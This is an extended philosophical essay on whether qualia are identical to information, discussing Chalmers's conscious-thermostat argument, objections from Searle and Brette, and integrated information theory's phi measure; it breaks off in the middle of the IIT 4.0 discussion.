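# Are qualia information? The identity claim and its panpsychist consequences

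## What it means to say that a quale is information

A quale (plural qualia) is what a particular experience is like for the one who has it, such as the look of red, the hurt of a pain or the smell of a skunk. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce brought the word into philosophy in 1866. Qualia are part of the mind-body problem, the question of how minds fit into a physical world. Some philosophers and neuroscientists answer part of that question by saying that a quale is nothing but information, or nothing but the processing of information. But almost any physical thing carries information of some sort, so if experience is information, even thermostats and rocks would seem to have experience. Whether this view implies that they do depends on what "information" means and how strictly one takes the word "is".

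In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Michael Tye uses the example of a customer in a paint shop who stares at a bright turquoise patch. What it is like to see the turquoise differs from what it is like to see a dull brown patch, and that difference is a difference in qualia. Hardly anyone denies that qualia exist in this broad sense. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, for features of an experience that could vary while everything the experience represents about the world stayed the same, and some add that qualia must be nonphysical and beyond description. Building those conditions into the definition more or less rules out in advance that a quale could be information about the world, or a physical pattern of any kind, so only the broad sense leaves open whether qualia are information.

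### What "information" can mean

Claude Shannon developed the mathematics of information for telephone and telegraph lines. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The amount of information in a message depends instead on how many messages the sender could have chosen. Shannon information is the selection of one state from a set of possible states, and if there are n equally likely states, each selection carries log₂ n bits. A fair coin toss has two possible outcomes and carries one bit. Tossing two coins has four and carries two bits, and rolling a die has six and carries about 2.58 bits. In the 2019 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, Luciano Floridi uses Edgar Allan Poe's raven as an example of a source that provides no information. The raven can answer only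 "nevermore", so its answer carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because the listener knows it before asking.

When the states are not equally likely, the average information is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries about 0.47 bits per toss. The formula does not refer to what a message means. As Weaver points out in his introduction to Shannon's theory, a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information.

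In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) takes from Shannon the idea of an information space, which is a set of possible states together with the pattern of differences among them. This is richer than a number of bits, which is a poor candidate for a quale. A die and a lamp that shines in one of six colours both carry 2.58 bits, and nobody could tell from that number what colour the lamp is. The colours people experience, for example, vary in hue, saturation and intensity, so they form a three-dimensional space in which turquoise is nearer to blue than to brown. The visual system also analyses light along three axes. Floridi's entry reports an objection from the philosopher William Harms that this is no longer Shannon's notion, because Shannon cared about how probabilities spread over the states and Chalmers cares about how the states relate to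 one another. The objection is fair as a matter of terminology, but it does little to weaken the idea, because a theory of qualia needs those relations.

Semantic information is information about something, and it can be true or false. When a red light flashes on a dashboard, the driver learns that the battery is flat. The light's being in one of two states, on or off, is Shannon information, while that the battery is flat is semantic information. Philosophers disagree over whether falsehoods count as semantic information. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, yet the caterer would rather have the false statement. Floridi counts only truths as semantic information, but Yehoshua Bar-Hillel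 and Rudolf Carnap, who built the first detailed theory of it, include falsehoods. Only the looser rule works for qualia. A person who hallucinates a turquoise patch has a turquoise quale although no such patch is there, so if that quale is semantic information, semantic information can be false.

Floridi describes a halfway case, which he calls environmental information. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, and a sunflower or a photocell can use such correlations without grasping any meaning. One can ask whether the rings are about the tree's age when no one is there to count them, and the same question will arise for the memory chip.

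Information processing is the lawful change of information states into other information states. Take two dice and a rule for adding them. The roll selects one of 36 equally likely pairs, which is about 5.17 bits, and the rule turns the pair into one of eleven totals, which carry about 3.27 bits on average. A child and a pocket calculator that follow this rule do the same processing. A sheet of paper with the two numbers written on it has the information but does no processing. So "a quale is information" and "a quale is information processing" are different claims. The processing version is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. *What Is Consciousness?* (Cooke, 2021) describes a recent family of theories of the processing sort, which hold that consciousness is equivalent to certain forms of inference.

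### Four claims about experience and information

Suppose a certain pattern of information occurs in people's brains whenever they report seeing turquoise, and never otherwise. One might draw four different conclusions from this, which writers on consciousness often fail to distinguish.

A weaker claim is that the experience correlates with the pattern, so that the two come and go together. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, starts by defining conscious information as whatever information in the brain correlates with the information in a person's reports. But correlation holds between two things. As the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1959) wrote in *Sensations and brain processes*, "You cannot correlate something with itself."

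One might instead say that the experience depends on the information, as a shadow depends on a lamp-post without being one. Chalmers argues for such a dependence when he holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon chips. He does not conclude that the experience is the organisation. His further hypothesis, the double-aspect principle, is an example of the next stronger claim, that information, or at least some of it, has an experienced aspect as well as a physical one.

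The strongest claim is that the turquoise quale is the information. According to this identity claim, there is only one thing, whereas the other claims leave two things, or two sides of one thing. Smart, who was arguing that sensations are brain processes, explained the relation with lightning. The flash is the electrical discharge, not a separate event that accompanies it. Two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. People talked about lightning before anyone knew of electricity, and about the Morning Star and the Evening Star before anyone knew that both were Venus. So it is no objection to the identity claim that "turquoise" does not mean anything about bits.

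Work on integrated information, the information a system specifies about itself as a whole beyond what its parts specify separately, has slid from claiming a correspondence with consciousness to claiming an identity. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, wrote that consciousness "corresponds to" a system's capacity to integrate information. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, specified a quale as a shape made up of informational relationships, and by then Tononi was also writing that consciousness is integrated information. Pockett (2014), in *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing*, objects to the change from "corresponds to" to "is". Tononi was free to strengthen his hypothesis, but evidence that two things correspond is not yet evidence that they are identical.

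Pockett thinks that experiments can test whether qualia correlate with information, but not whether they are information. If a quale is a certain kind of information, then a machine with that information has the quale, and nobody knows how to check whether the machine feels anything. Smart had already conceded something similar for brain processes. He thought no experiment could decide between his view that experiences are brain processes and the view that experience is a by-product of the brain with no effects of its own, so the choice had to rest on simplicity. The rival view needs an extra law of nature for every link between a brain process and a sensation. Smart compared it to a theory that no evidence can refute but no geologist takes seriously, the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's claim that God made the earth around 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks.

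The comparison persuades only those who think the identity leaves nothing unexplained, and Chalmers thinks it leaves something. In his view, someone who says "you have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but not how it is a gene" is mistaken about what a gene is, but asking why the brain's sorting and reporting of colours comes with any experience is not a mistake of this kind. Skokowski's *Sensing Qualia* (2022) adds that one can declare a quale identical with some internal state, examine the state for as long as one likes, and find no yellow in it. Smart answers this last point well by saying that the experience of seeing yellow is not itself yellow, so nobody should expect to find yellow there. Chalmers's point is harder to answer. A defender of identity has to say that asking why this information comes with experience is like asking why the Morning Star always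 turns up with the Evening Star, and has to explain why the two questions do not feel alike.

Skokowski also describes a difficulty that helps explain why someone would identify qualia with information rather than brain processes. If a burning pain is the firing of certain neurons in Fred's head, then no one else can have a burning pain, because no one else has those neurons. Identifying pain with human brain states in general still excludes dogs, reptiles and molluscs. Information isn't tied to a particular material, so the same sentence can appear on paper or on a screen, and the same pattern of differences can occur in Fred and in an octopus. But this is also a problem, because the pattern can occur in things much less like Fred than an octopus is.

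### From identity to experience everywhere

If each quale is some piece of information, then qualia form a subset of information, in the way that whales form a subset of mammals. The identity claim by itself does not tell anyone how large the subset is. It may be the whole, so that every bit in the world is a quale, or it may be a tiny corner. To get any further one has to name the kind of information that all qualia are and that nothing but qualia are. Call it K. The argument then runs:

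1. Qualia are information of kind K: to be a quale is to be information of that kind.
2. Almost every physical thing contains information of kind K.
3. So almost every physical thing has experience.

The part of step 1 after the colon matters because the argument would fail if K were merely some large class to which qualia belong. Whales are mammals, and almost every county has mammals, but it does not follow that almost every county has whales. The weaker claims fall short for similar reasons. A correlation in human brains does not establish whether rocks have experience, since rocks give no reports. If experience merely requires information, there can still be any amount of information without experience, as there can be oxygen without fire.

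The plausibility of step 2 depends on what kind of information K is. If K is Shannon information of any sort, the step is close to trivial, because a thing needs only more than one possible state and, on Chalmers's account of physically embodied information, a causal pathway that can transmit the differences between states. If K is semantic information, the step is doubtful, because it is unclear whether a stone is about anything. If K is a particular sort of information processing, the step's plausibility depends on what it takes for an object to carry out a process.

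The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines panpsychism as the view that mentality is fundamental and present throughout the natural world. By mentality, its defenders today mostly mean experience, however simple, and they do not credit electrons with thoughts. The view differs from the conclusion in step 3 in two ways. A panpsychist need not think that a rock has experience, only that its basic parts do, whereas step 3 applies to the rock itself if the rock as a whole has information of kind K. And someone could accept step 3 but deny that experience is fundamental, by holding that information is just a pattern in matter and that matter comes first. People who accept the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", which makes information the basis of physics, can't take this position. Panprotopsychism is a more cautious view, on which basic things have properties that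 are not experiences but can make up experiences when they combine in the right way. A panprotopsychist about information would reject step 1 and say that information is the raw material of qualia.

One response to the argument is to accept that experience is very widespread. Chalmers leaves the question open but thinks this is less implausible than people suppose. The thermostat is a test case for this response because it is about as simple as an information-bearing device can be. The electron is another, because anyone who attributes experience to the smallest things has to explain how small experiences could combine into a larger one.

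Another response is to narrow K until step 2 is false. The narrowing needs some justification besides the wish to exclude rocks, and Pockett suspects that defenders of integrated information chose their K to fit brain processes that researchers already associated with consciousness. Photodiodes and cameras are test cases for the restriction to integrated information, as is a grid of logic gates, which can be highly integrated while doing hardly any interesting processing. The unconscious parts of the brain present a contrasting difficulty, since they process plenty of information that no one reports feeling. If every object runs every program, as some philosophers have argued, restricting K to processing excludes nothing, not even a rock.

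The remaining response is to deny the identity, and Pockett gives two arguments for this. The first is that everyone else defines information as independent of minds, and nothing can be both independent of minds and the essence of mind. This is too quick, because a headache also exists whether or not any observer knows of it, and the definitions may require no more independence than that. The second argument, which is better, is that information is abstract. A particular copy of Dante's *Inferno* is paper and ink that carry information but are not themselves information. Similarly, a brain that encodes the sight of an octopus is neurons and ions. If those neurons and ions are conscious, Pockett says, their physical arrangement makes them so, and the theory is no longer about information. A defender can answer that "information" here always meant physically embodied information, but then has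 to say what the embodiment contributes.

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, which Tye retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a weaker objection to the claim that qualia are information than it first appears. Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room, then walks out, sees a red rose and learns what red is like. She seems to have had all the information without the quale. But she had only semantic information about the brain states of people who see red, and her own brain had never been in one of those states. An identity theorist can say that the quale is the state, and that a complete description of a state does not put anyone into it. Many physicalists add that Mary gains a new concept of a property she already knew under another description, much as one can discover that Cicero is Tully.

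The memory chip and the swapped colours are the hardest cases for the claim that a quale is information. If a chip's contents exist only for someone who reads them, they cannot be a quale, which exists for the one who has it and needs no outside reader. And if two people could have all the same information while one saw red where the other saw green, their qualia would differ, so qualia could not be information.

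## The thermostat: if all information is felt

If a device as simple as a household thermostat has experience, almost everything does. Chalmers (1996) works through this case in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* that he labels "Some Speculation", where he looks for basic laws that connect physical facts with experience. He had already argued that people experience whatever information their brains make directly available for controlling behaviour, but "available for control" is too vague and high-level a notion to expect in a basic law. Information is a simpler notion, and it can occur in silicon as well as in neurons.

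### One information space, realized twice

An information space by itself is abstract, like a set of numbers. Chalmers distinguishes two sorts of structure in it. Relational structure is the pattern of differences among the states, such as the order of points along a line. Combinatorial structure comes from building a state out of smaller ones. A ten-digit binary message, for example, has ten elements, each with its own two-state space. Chalmers borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference" to say when a physical object realizes such a space.

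A light switch can sit at infinitely many positions, but most of this variation has no effect on the light. The light is on until the switch is about a third of the way down, and off beyond that. So the switch has only two states that make a difference to the light. A dimmer has a continuous range of such states. A compact disc has combinatorial structure, because each pit or flat stretch on the playing side has its own effect on the player, while a mark on the reverse side has none. Two good pressings of the same recording are therefore in the same information state, although they differ in many microscopic ways.

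On this account, an object realizes an information space only with respect to some causal pathway. The switch's colour doesn't affect the light, but it does affect a camera pointed at the wall, so the switch realizes a different space along that pathway. Since every cause makes some difference to its effects, there is information in this sense wherever there is causation.

Experiences also realize information spaces. We need not look for a pathway to find these spaces, because experiences resemble and differ from one another in their own right. The view from a window belongs to a much larger space than a single shade of colour, because it has a shade at each place in the visual field, much as a message has a digit at each position.

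The double-aspect principle connects these two kinds of realization. Its first claim is that whenever an experience realizes an information state, something in the brain realizes the same state. This is fairly safe, even though nobody knows exactly how the brain codes the state. Someone who can see that two shades differ can also say so or point to the darker one, and she could do neither unless some difference in her brain produced those responses. The second claim is bolder. Chalmers suggests that "at least some" of the information that physical things realize is also realized by an experience. The thermostat has experience only if that "some" includes the information it realizes.

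Chalmers arrived at the principle by asking why people make such strange claims about their own experience. When someone looks at a tomato, the parts of the brain that produce speech receive only a position on the visual system's three colour axes, with no access to wavelengths or firing rates. Asked how red differs from green, such a system can only answer that they are just different, and it will naturally call the difference one of "quality". So information states explain why people judge that they have qualia, and Chalmers thinks it would be an odd coincidence if qualia depended on something else. That is a good reason to look to information when explaining human experience, but it doesn't support the claim that a thermostat has experience, because a thermostat makes no judgments about its own states.

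Chalmers is a dualist and, despite his talk of two aspects, does not claim that a quale is information. He holds that felt properties are distinct from physical ones and that laws of nature, which he calls psychophysical laws, connect the two. On the most cautious reading of his principle, "information" is only a convenient name for the structure they share. The argument from identity to experience everywhere therefore doesn't apply to him as it stands. But a law that matched an experience to every physically realized information state would also imply that thermostats have experiences. He said he was much more confident of dualism than of panpsychism, and he ended the chapter by saying that the key to a fundamental theory more likely than not lay elsewhere.

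### What a thermostat would feel

Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees and the cooling above 24. The air can be at any temperature, but only three states of the device make a difference to anything, one for heating, one for cooling and one for no action. If all information is felt, each of these has its own felt state. The thermostat's experience would change when the room warms from 23 degrees to 25, but stay the same between 19 and 23.

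Chalmers compares these felt states to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but he largely withdraws the comparison because even a uniform grey field has two dimensions and a rich character of its own. The thermostat's states would differ from one another but have no further structure. He thinks people cannot imagine them, just as they cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat. He has in mind an unarticulated "flash" of experience with no accompanying thought. The computer scientist John McCarthy had credited thermostats with beliefs, but Chalmers does not claim that they think, and he denies that they are intelligent or conscious of themselves.

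One might object that a thermostat has no room inside it for anyone to have the experience. Chalmers replies that looking inside a brain wouldn't reveal a subject either. Strictly speaking, he says, a person has experiences, not her brain, and any experience associated with a thermostat would be related to it as hers are to her brain. Someone who thinks that experiences are brain processes can reject this and say that, once people knew which processes experiences are, a full examination of a thermostat would settle whether it has any.

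### From mice to thermostats

Chalmers reaches the thermostat by considering progressively simpler systems. Hardly anyone doubts that dogs have experience, and he sees little reason to doubt that mice do, since their eyes and brains make many distinctions that guide what they do. It is natural to suppose that each of these distinctions corresponds to a difference in how things seem to the mouse. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions and so presumably experience less. If experience stopped somewhere in this series while perception continued, either rich experience would vanish suddenly or some animals would perceive a great deal but experience very little of it. He finds it at least as plausible that experience and perception diminish together. The series ends with the simplest thing that can make a distinction and act on it, which is a thermostat or something like one.

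Chalmers makes the same move, somewhat mischievously, in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd had proposed small neural networks as models of consciousness, and Chalmers asks why anyone who accepts a model with five units should refuse one with a single unit. He also looks for an essential ingredient that simple systems lack. Making distinctions and using them to control behaviour seems essential, but a very simple system can do that. The ability to report experiences cannot be the missing ingredient, since cats and dogs lack it too. Nor does it seem to be the ability to think about experiences, since people see the fringes of the visual field without thinking about it. Complexity itself cannot be the ingredient either, because it matters only for what it makes possible, such as reproduction and adaptation in living things.

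But people have other reasons for thinking that mice have experience. Mice have nerve cells arranged much like ours, share ancestors with us, and squeal when hurt. These reasons are weaker for slugs and don't apply to thermostats at all, so anyone who thinks that any of them matters has a non-arbitrary place to stop attributing experience. The descending series is good evidence that experience does not require language or self-reflection, but it does not establish that making distinctions is enough for experience.

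### Whether there has to be a threshold

Chalmers gives an argument against drawing a line between systems that have experience and systems that don't. If complex systems have experience and simple ones don't, then for some n, a system with n elements has none and a system with n + 1 elements has some. Any choice of n seems arbitrary, and a theory on which even the simplest systems have experience doesn't have to make one. He allows that experience could "wink in" at some point, so he claims only that such a theory is simpler, not that he has proved it.

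Much of the arbitrariness of a threshold comes from counting elements. A wire bent into a ring with a small gap carries no current until another centimetre of wire closes the gap. That threshold is sharp but not arbitrary, because the current depends on whether the circuit is complete, not on how long the wire is. If complexity matters to experience only through what it makes possible, as Chalmers says in the commentary on Lloyd, then one more element might complete whatever organisation experience needs. He would answer that nobody has been able to say what that organisation is. That is true, but our present ignorance gives little reason to think that no such organisation exists.

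Another reply is that the boundary exists but is vague. A man who loses his hairs one by one does not become bald at any particular hair, and perhaps a slug is a borderline case of experience, as a half-bald man is a borderline case of baldness. The philosopher David Albert suggested that "consciousness" is as vague a word as "measurement" or "macroscopic". Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks there is a fact of the matter about whether a system is conscious. A man has an exact number of hairs, and the only open question is whether to call him bald. Chalmers thinks that experience does not consist of more basic facts in the way that baldness does, so whether a system is conscious cannot be an open question in the same way.

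This answer depends on his dualism. Someone who identifies experience with brain processes or with information has a counterpart to the hairs, namely the exact facts about the neurons or the information, and can say that in some creatures these facts neither clearly amount to experience nor clearly fall short of it. So the threshold argument gives a dualist more reason to accept conscious thermostats than it gives an identity theorist, even though the identity claim seemed to lead there most directly.

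It is hard to make sense of a borderline experience. A sound can fade until it is barely audible, but a barely audible sound is still heard. Drowsiness is a more plausible example, since people often cannot say when they stopped being aware of the room, but that may only mean that they do not remember. "Alive" has borderline cases because living things have several features, and a virus has some of them without the others. It is unclear whether experience has parts that can occur without the others in this way, and anyone who thinks experience has borderline cases would need to say what those parts are.

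Chalmers mentions a gradual option of his own. Simple systems might have only protophenomenal properties, the raw material of experience that panprotopsychists believe in. Experience could then emerge by degrees as systems grow more complex, and thermostats would not have experience in the ordinary sense. He admits that this option requires a class of properties that nobody understands.

Chalmers's last reason for accepting conscious thermostats is that fundamental properties tend to be widespread. Mass and charge occur in the simplest things and throughout the universe, so if experience is fundamental too, it would be odd for it to appear only late and in a few complicated systems. This reason is weaker than it seems, because physicists discovered mass and charge through their effects on how simple things behave. It is no surprise, then, that the fundamental properties they know about occur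 in simple things. On Chalmers's own view, a physical account of behaviour never needs to mention experience, and people know of experience only from their own case, so there is little reason to expect it to follow the same pattern. The argument also does not apply if experience is not fundamental.

### Rocks, and the word "panpsychism"

If every information state has an experience, then experience extends far beyond thermostats. A rock expands and contracts as the temperature changes, and even an electron has different states. Chalmers would not quite say that a rock has experiences, though. We pick out a thermostat as a device that processes information, so there is one obvious set of states whose experiences count as the thermostat's. We pick out a rock only as an object. It contains many small systems with information states, but their experiences are no more the rock's than Chalmers's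 experiences are his office's. This distinction affects which thing an experience is attributed to, but it doesn't reduce the amount of experience in the world. The rock would still be full of conscious systems, so a reader who objects to conscious rocks is unlikely to be satisfied.

He hesitates to use the word "panpsychism" partly for this reason and partly because "mind" suggests much more than a bare flash of experience, let alone a protophenomenal property. He mainly objects that the word suggests the experiences of atoms come first and a human experience is somehow their sum. On the informational view, a complex experience could instead correspond to the information state of a whole system. With these caveats, he concedes that the view can probably be fairly called a variety of panpsychism. He adds that it can become more appealing over time, because experience no longer arises in sudden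 spikes in a few isolated systems.

### Searle's review

John Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, his review of Chalmers's book, took the conscious thermostat as proof that the argument had gone badly wrong. He compared Chalmers to someone who works out that 2 + 2 = 7 and decides that perhaps it does. Searle argued that rain hitting the ground contains information in Chalmers's thin sense, because it changes the ground, so if all information is felt, the Milky Way and one's stomach would be conscious too.

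Searle also argues that brains cause consciousness through specific neurobiological processes, which scientists only partly understand. Anything else that causes consciousness must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum a brain needs to cause it, just as a diesel engine must have at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He says the thermostat on his wall doesn't have enough structure to be even a remote candidate. He adds that "thermostat" doesn't name a type of physical object. One thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends, another uses mercury that expands, and a person who watches a thermometer and switches the furnace on and off would do just as well.

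Chalmers (1997) replied in a letter that the "right causal powers" turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness, which is true but unhelpful, and that the structure consciousness requires is what is in dispute. The engine comparison rather supports him. An engineer can compare a diesel engine with a petrol engine because she knows that power is the quantity that matters and can measure it in both. Nobody knows the corresponding quantity for consciousness, so nobody can check that a thermostat has too little of it.

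In his published answer to Chalmers's letter, Searle added that a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head removes consciousness by interfering with particular brain processes, and that consciousness returns when some of them start up again. Nothing in a thermostat is remotely like these processes. In a longer reply on his website, Chalmers says that this is a reason to suspend judgment about whether simple systems are conscious, not to rule it out. That seems logically right, since finding out how brains produce experience does not show that nothing else does. But there is also no evidence that simple systems are conscious, and it is reasonable for Searle to put the burden of proof on the person making the surprising claim.

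Searle's point that thermostats come in many kinds is a weaker objection. Chalmers holds that organisation matters and material does not, so he can say that the metal strip and the mercury have the same three bare states. The person who watches the thermometer is a harder case for him. If all information is felt, then the system made up of her, the thermometer and the switch has a very simple experience of its own, in addition to her rich one.

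Searle and Chalmers also argued about whether Chalmers holds the view. Searle had described him as explicitly committed to it, and Chalmers replied that he had explored it and remained agnostic. The book supports this, since its double-aspect principle applies to "at least some" information, and only the version without that limit implies panpsychism. Chalmers adds in the website reply that he is neutral between the two versions and is not committed even to the principle itself. Searle's impression is understandable, though, because the book gives several arguments for the unlimited version and only a few tentative suggestions for the limit. Chalmers also says there that he suspects there is a limit but that thermostats might still fall within it.

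Searle's last objection was that information exists only relative to observers, because something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it as one. If we leave observers out, he says, everything contains information and the notion is empty. Chalmers answers that everything has mass too, but the notion of mass is not empty, because the sun's particular, very large mass explains its gravity. Likewise, each system realizes particular information, and which information it realizes is an objective matter. This answer is convincing for the thermostat's metal strip, which would go on bending and closing its circuit if everyone forgot what thermostats were for. It is less clear that it works for the contents of a memory chip.

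### Frozen time and a thermostat's laws

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, also denies that thermostats are conscious, but he thinks Searle's appeal to biology to show that only brains are conscious is circular. Brette's first argument comes from the television series *Bewitched*, in which the witch Samantha twitches her nose to freeze everyone else, then twitches it again and they carry on without noticing anything. Brette takes it as clear that the frozen people experienced nothing in the meantime. He concludes that a thermostat that stays in one state experiences nothing either, because it is in the same condition.

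Chalmers had raised this question himself, and was somewhat drawn to the idea that experience requires activity. He was unsure whether there is any basic difference between a thermostat actively causing something and one just sitting there. The comparison with *Bewitched* is also loose, because the spell stops every process in the people it freezes, whereas a thermostat keeping the heating on still has current flowing through it. And even if Brette is right about the constant periods, a thermostat changes state several times a day, so his argument would leave it with a brief experience each time.

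He argues next that a thermostat cannot be aware of temperature. If someone replaced its temperature sensor with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work the same way, so the link with temperature exists only for an outside observer. This would be a strong objection to the claim that a thermostat feels hot or cold, but Chalmers sets semantic information aside and says only that it has three different states of experience. As a reader remarked under Brette's post, a current injected into the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light when no light is there, so an experience can occur without its usual external cause.

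Brette's most interesting objection is that a brain and a thermostat don't belong on one scale. In his view, what distinguishes a brain is less the amount of information it contains than its ability to build models of how its sensory signals change and how they depend on what it does. He imagines a tiny scientist locked inside a thermostat with a single signal that is either on or off, whereas Chalmers gives the device three states. In an ordinary thermostat the signal triggers the heating automatically, so signal and action always coincide, and the scientist observes only something switching on and off. If the scientist had a memory and could choose when to heat, it would discover that heating makes the signal switch after a delay, and that the time the signal takes to switch back depends on how long the heating was on. These laws would amount to a concept of temperature from the inside.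 An ordinary thermostat has no memory and cannot choose when to heat. Chalmers had challenged his critics to name something that a thermostat lacks and experience requires. Brette offers a candidate that is not arbitrary, but he does not show that experience requires it.

### Too many experiences

Chalmers worried less about the thermostat than about the number of experiences that the unlimited principle would put inside a single head. Information that a person processes unconsciously would have its own experiences, which would belong to some other subject. Worse, tracing a slightly different causal pathway through the same brain, or dividing up the pathway's effects slightly differently, gives a slightly different information space. If each of these spaces has an experience, a person shares her brain with a number of near-duplicates whose experiences differ only slightly from hers.

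He therefore considered limiting the principle. Perhaps only "natural" or active kinds of causation count. Or perhaps an information state is felt only when the system amplifies it, so that it makes a large difference, and the degree of amplification sets the intensity of the experience. But he saw that plenty of amplified information does not seem to be conscious, and that amplification is hard to define precisely. Requiring amplification would not obviously exclude the thermostat, since a strip of metal that bends by a millimetre can turn on a furnace that heats a whole house.

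## The photodiode and the camera: if only integrated information is felt

Chalmers wanted a limit on which information is felt, and amplification did not provide a convincing one. Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), now in its fourth version, is the most developed attempt to set such a limit. It holds that only integrated information is felt, an idea Tononi explained in 2008 with a photodiode and a digital camera.

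### One photodiode and a million

In one thought experiment, a person and a photodiode (a small component that responds to light) face a blank screen that switches on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode passes a high current or a low one. They do the job equally well, but most people think only the person sees anything. Tononi's explanation of the difference starts with how many alternatives each of them rules out. The photodiode has two states, so when the screen lights up it rules out one alternative and generates log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The person's experience of a lit screen rules out darkness, but also a blue screen, a checkerboard and every frame of every film she could have been watching, so it is one of an enormous number of possible experiences.

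This can't be the whole explanation, because a camera also rules out a great deal. Tononi imagined a sensor chip with a million photodiodes, each on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which makes a million bits, and it responds differently to every frame of every film, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Tononi's answer is that the chip is really a million separate devices with one bit each. Each photodiode responds to the light that falls on it and has no effect on its neighbours, so if someone sawed the chip into a million pieces, each piece would work as before.

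To turn this into a number, Tononi asked how much one could infer from a system's present state about its state a moment earlier, if all the earlier states were equally likely to begin with. He then asked the same of each part alone, replacing its input from the other parts with random noise. Phi is the information obtained from the whole minus the sum of the information obtained from the parts.

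Suppose two units, A and B, are each on or off, and at every tick each copies the other. If A is now on and B is off, then a moment ago A was off and B was on. That singles out one of four possible earlier states, so the whole yields 2 bits about its past. But A got its present state from B, so A's being on is no evidence about whether A was on before. A yields 0 bits about its own past, and so does B. Phi is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each unit instead copies itself, the whole still yields 2 bits, but A and B each yield 1 bit about their own pasts, so phi is 2 − 2 = 0. The camera chip is like the second pair, with a million bits for the whole and a million for the parts together, so its phi is also 0.

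The result depends on where one divides the system, and Tononi's rule is to use the division that makes the least difference. Four units in two separate swapping pairs yield 4 bits of information. Splitting either pair would lose some of that information, but separating one pair from the other loses none, so phi for the four is zero. Without this rule, any two conscious people would make up a third conscious being, since a cut through either brain would lose a lot of information.

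Tononi accepted that a lone photodiode, with a sensor that drives a detector, has "exactly 1 bit" of consciousness. Under his 2008 theory, the camera as a whole was therefore not conscious but its million photodiodes were, and the theory gave no reason to exclude a thermostat. The photodiode's bit would not be an experience of light, though. Only the differences among the device's own states count, so a heat sensor with the same wiring would have the same quale. Tononi would therefore agree with Brette that a thermostat's link with temperature exists only for outside observers, so this point is not an objection to his theory.

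### Six axioms

The current version of the theory starts from experience rather than from devices. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) look for properties that every conceivable experience must have and translate each one into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. Their example is waking from dreamless sleep to see a white wall, a bed and one's own body. They call the existence of the experience the zeroth axiom and add five more axioms.

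| Axiom | Claim about every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units take and make a difference |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The system makes a difference to itself |
| Information | It is this particular one | Its state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | It is one whole | It does this as a whole that no division leaves intact |
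| Exclusion | It contains this much, no more and no less | It consists of a definite set of units |
| Composition | It has parts that stand in relations | Subsets of the units have causes and effects that overlap |

*Integrated information theory*, an earlier statement of the theory, listed five axioms, treating existence and intrinsicality as one. It required the axioms to be self-evident, true of all experiences and complete. Space, time and a sense of self are not among them. Albantakis and colleagues argue that an experience without any of these is conceivable, and that people come close to having such experiences in dreams, in meditation and on drugs.

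They also hold that anything that meets all the physical requirements is conscious, because no further property is essential to experience. This is the weakest step in the argument. Someone could make a similar list for tunes: a tune takes time, has parts in a certain order, and is one tune and not two. A handshake meets all these requirements but is not a tune, because the list leaves out that a tune consists of notes. Being felt is to experience what consisting of notes is to a tune. The zeroth axiom covers this, but its physical translation, taking and making a difference, also applies to batteries and billiard balls. If experience is a kind of causal power, the axioms might tell us what its physical basis is like, but they don't establish that experience is a causal power. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to physical requirements as an "inference to a good explanation",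 which is a more modest claim and means that the theory has to be judged by how much it explains.

### The causal power of a system over itself

As Cooke points out, "information" in IIT does not mean Shannon information. It means the power of a system's present state to affect the system itself, which is supposed to exist whether or not anyone observes it, contrary to Searle's view of information. Suppose the present state gives some particular next state a probability p, and that this next state would have had the probability p₀ if every present state were equally likely. The intrinsic information about that effect is then

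p × log₂(p / p₀).

A similar calculation covers the system's causes. If a unit makes its own next state certain where chance would give one half, the formula gives 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. If the system also includes a second unit that changes at random regardless of the first, any joint next state has a probability of at most one half, against one quarter by chance, so the result falls to 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. An ordinary Shannon measure would still give 1 bit. Adding another random unit lowers the result to 0.25. A system therefore can't gain intrinsic information by including surroundings that it doesn't control, which helps give it a natural border.

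System phi (φₛ) measures how much of this power disappears when noise replaces the connections between parts. As in 2008, the calculation uses the least damaging division, but it now adjusts for how many connections each division cuts. It also measures causes and effects separately and keeps the smaller result, so φₛ is zero for any system in which influence runs only one way. A part that affects the rest but receives nothing back therefore does not belong to the system.

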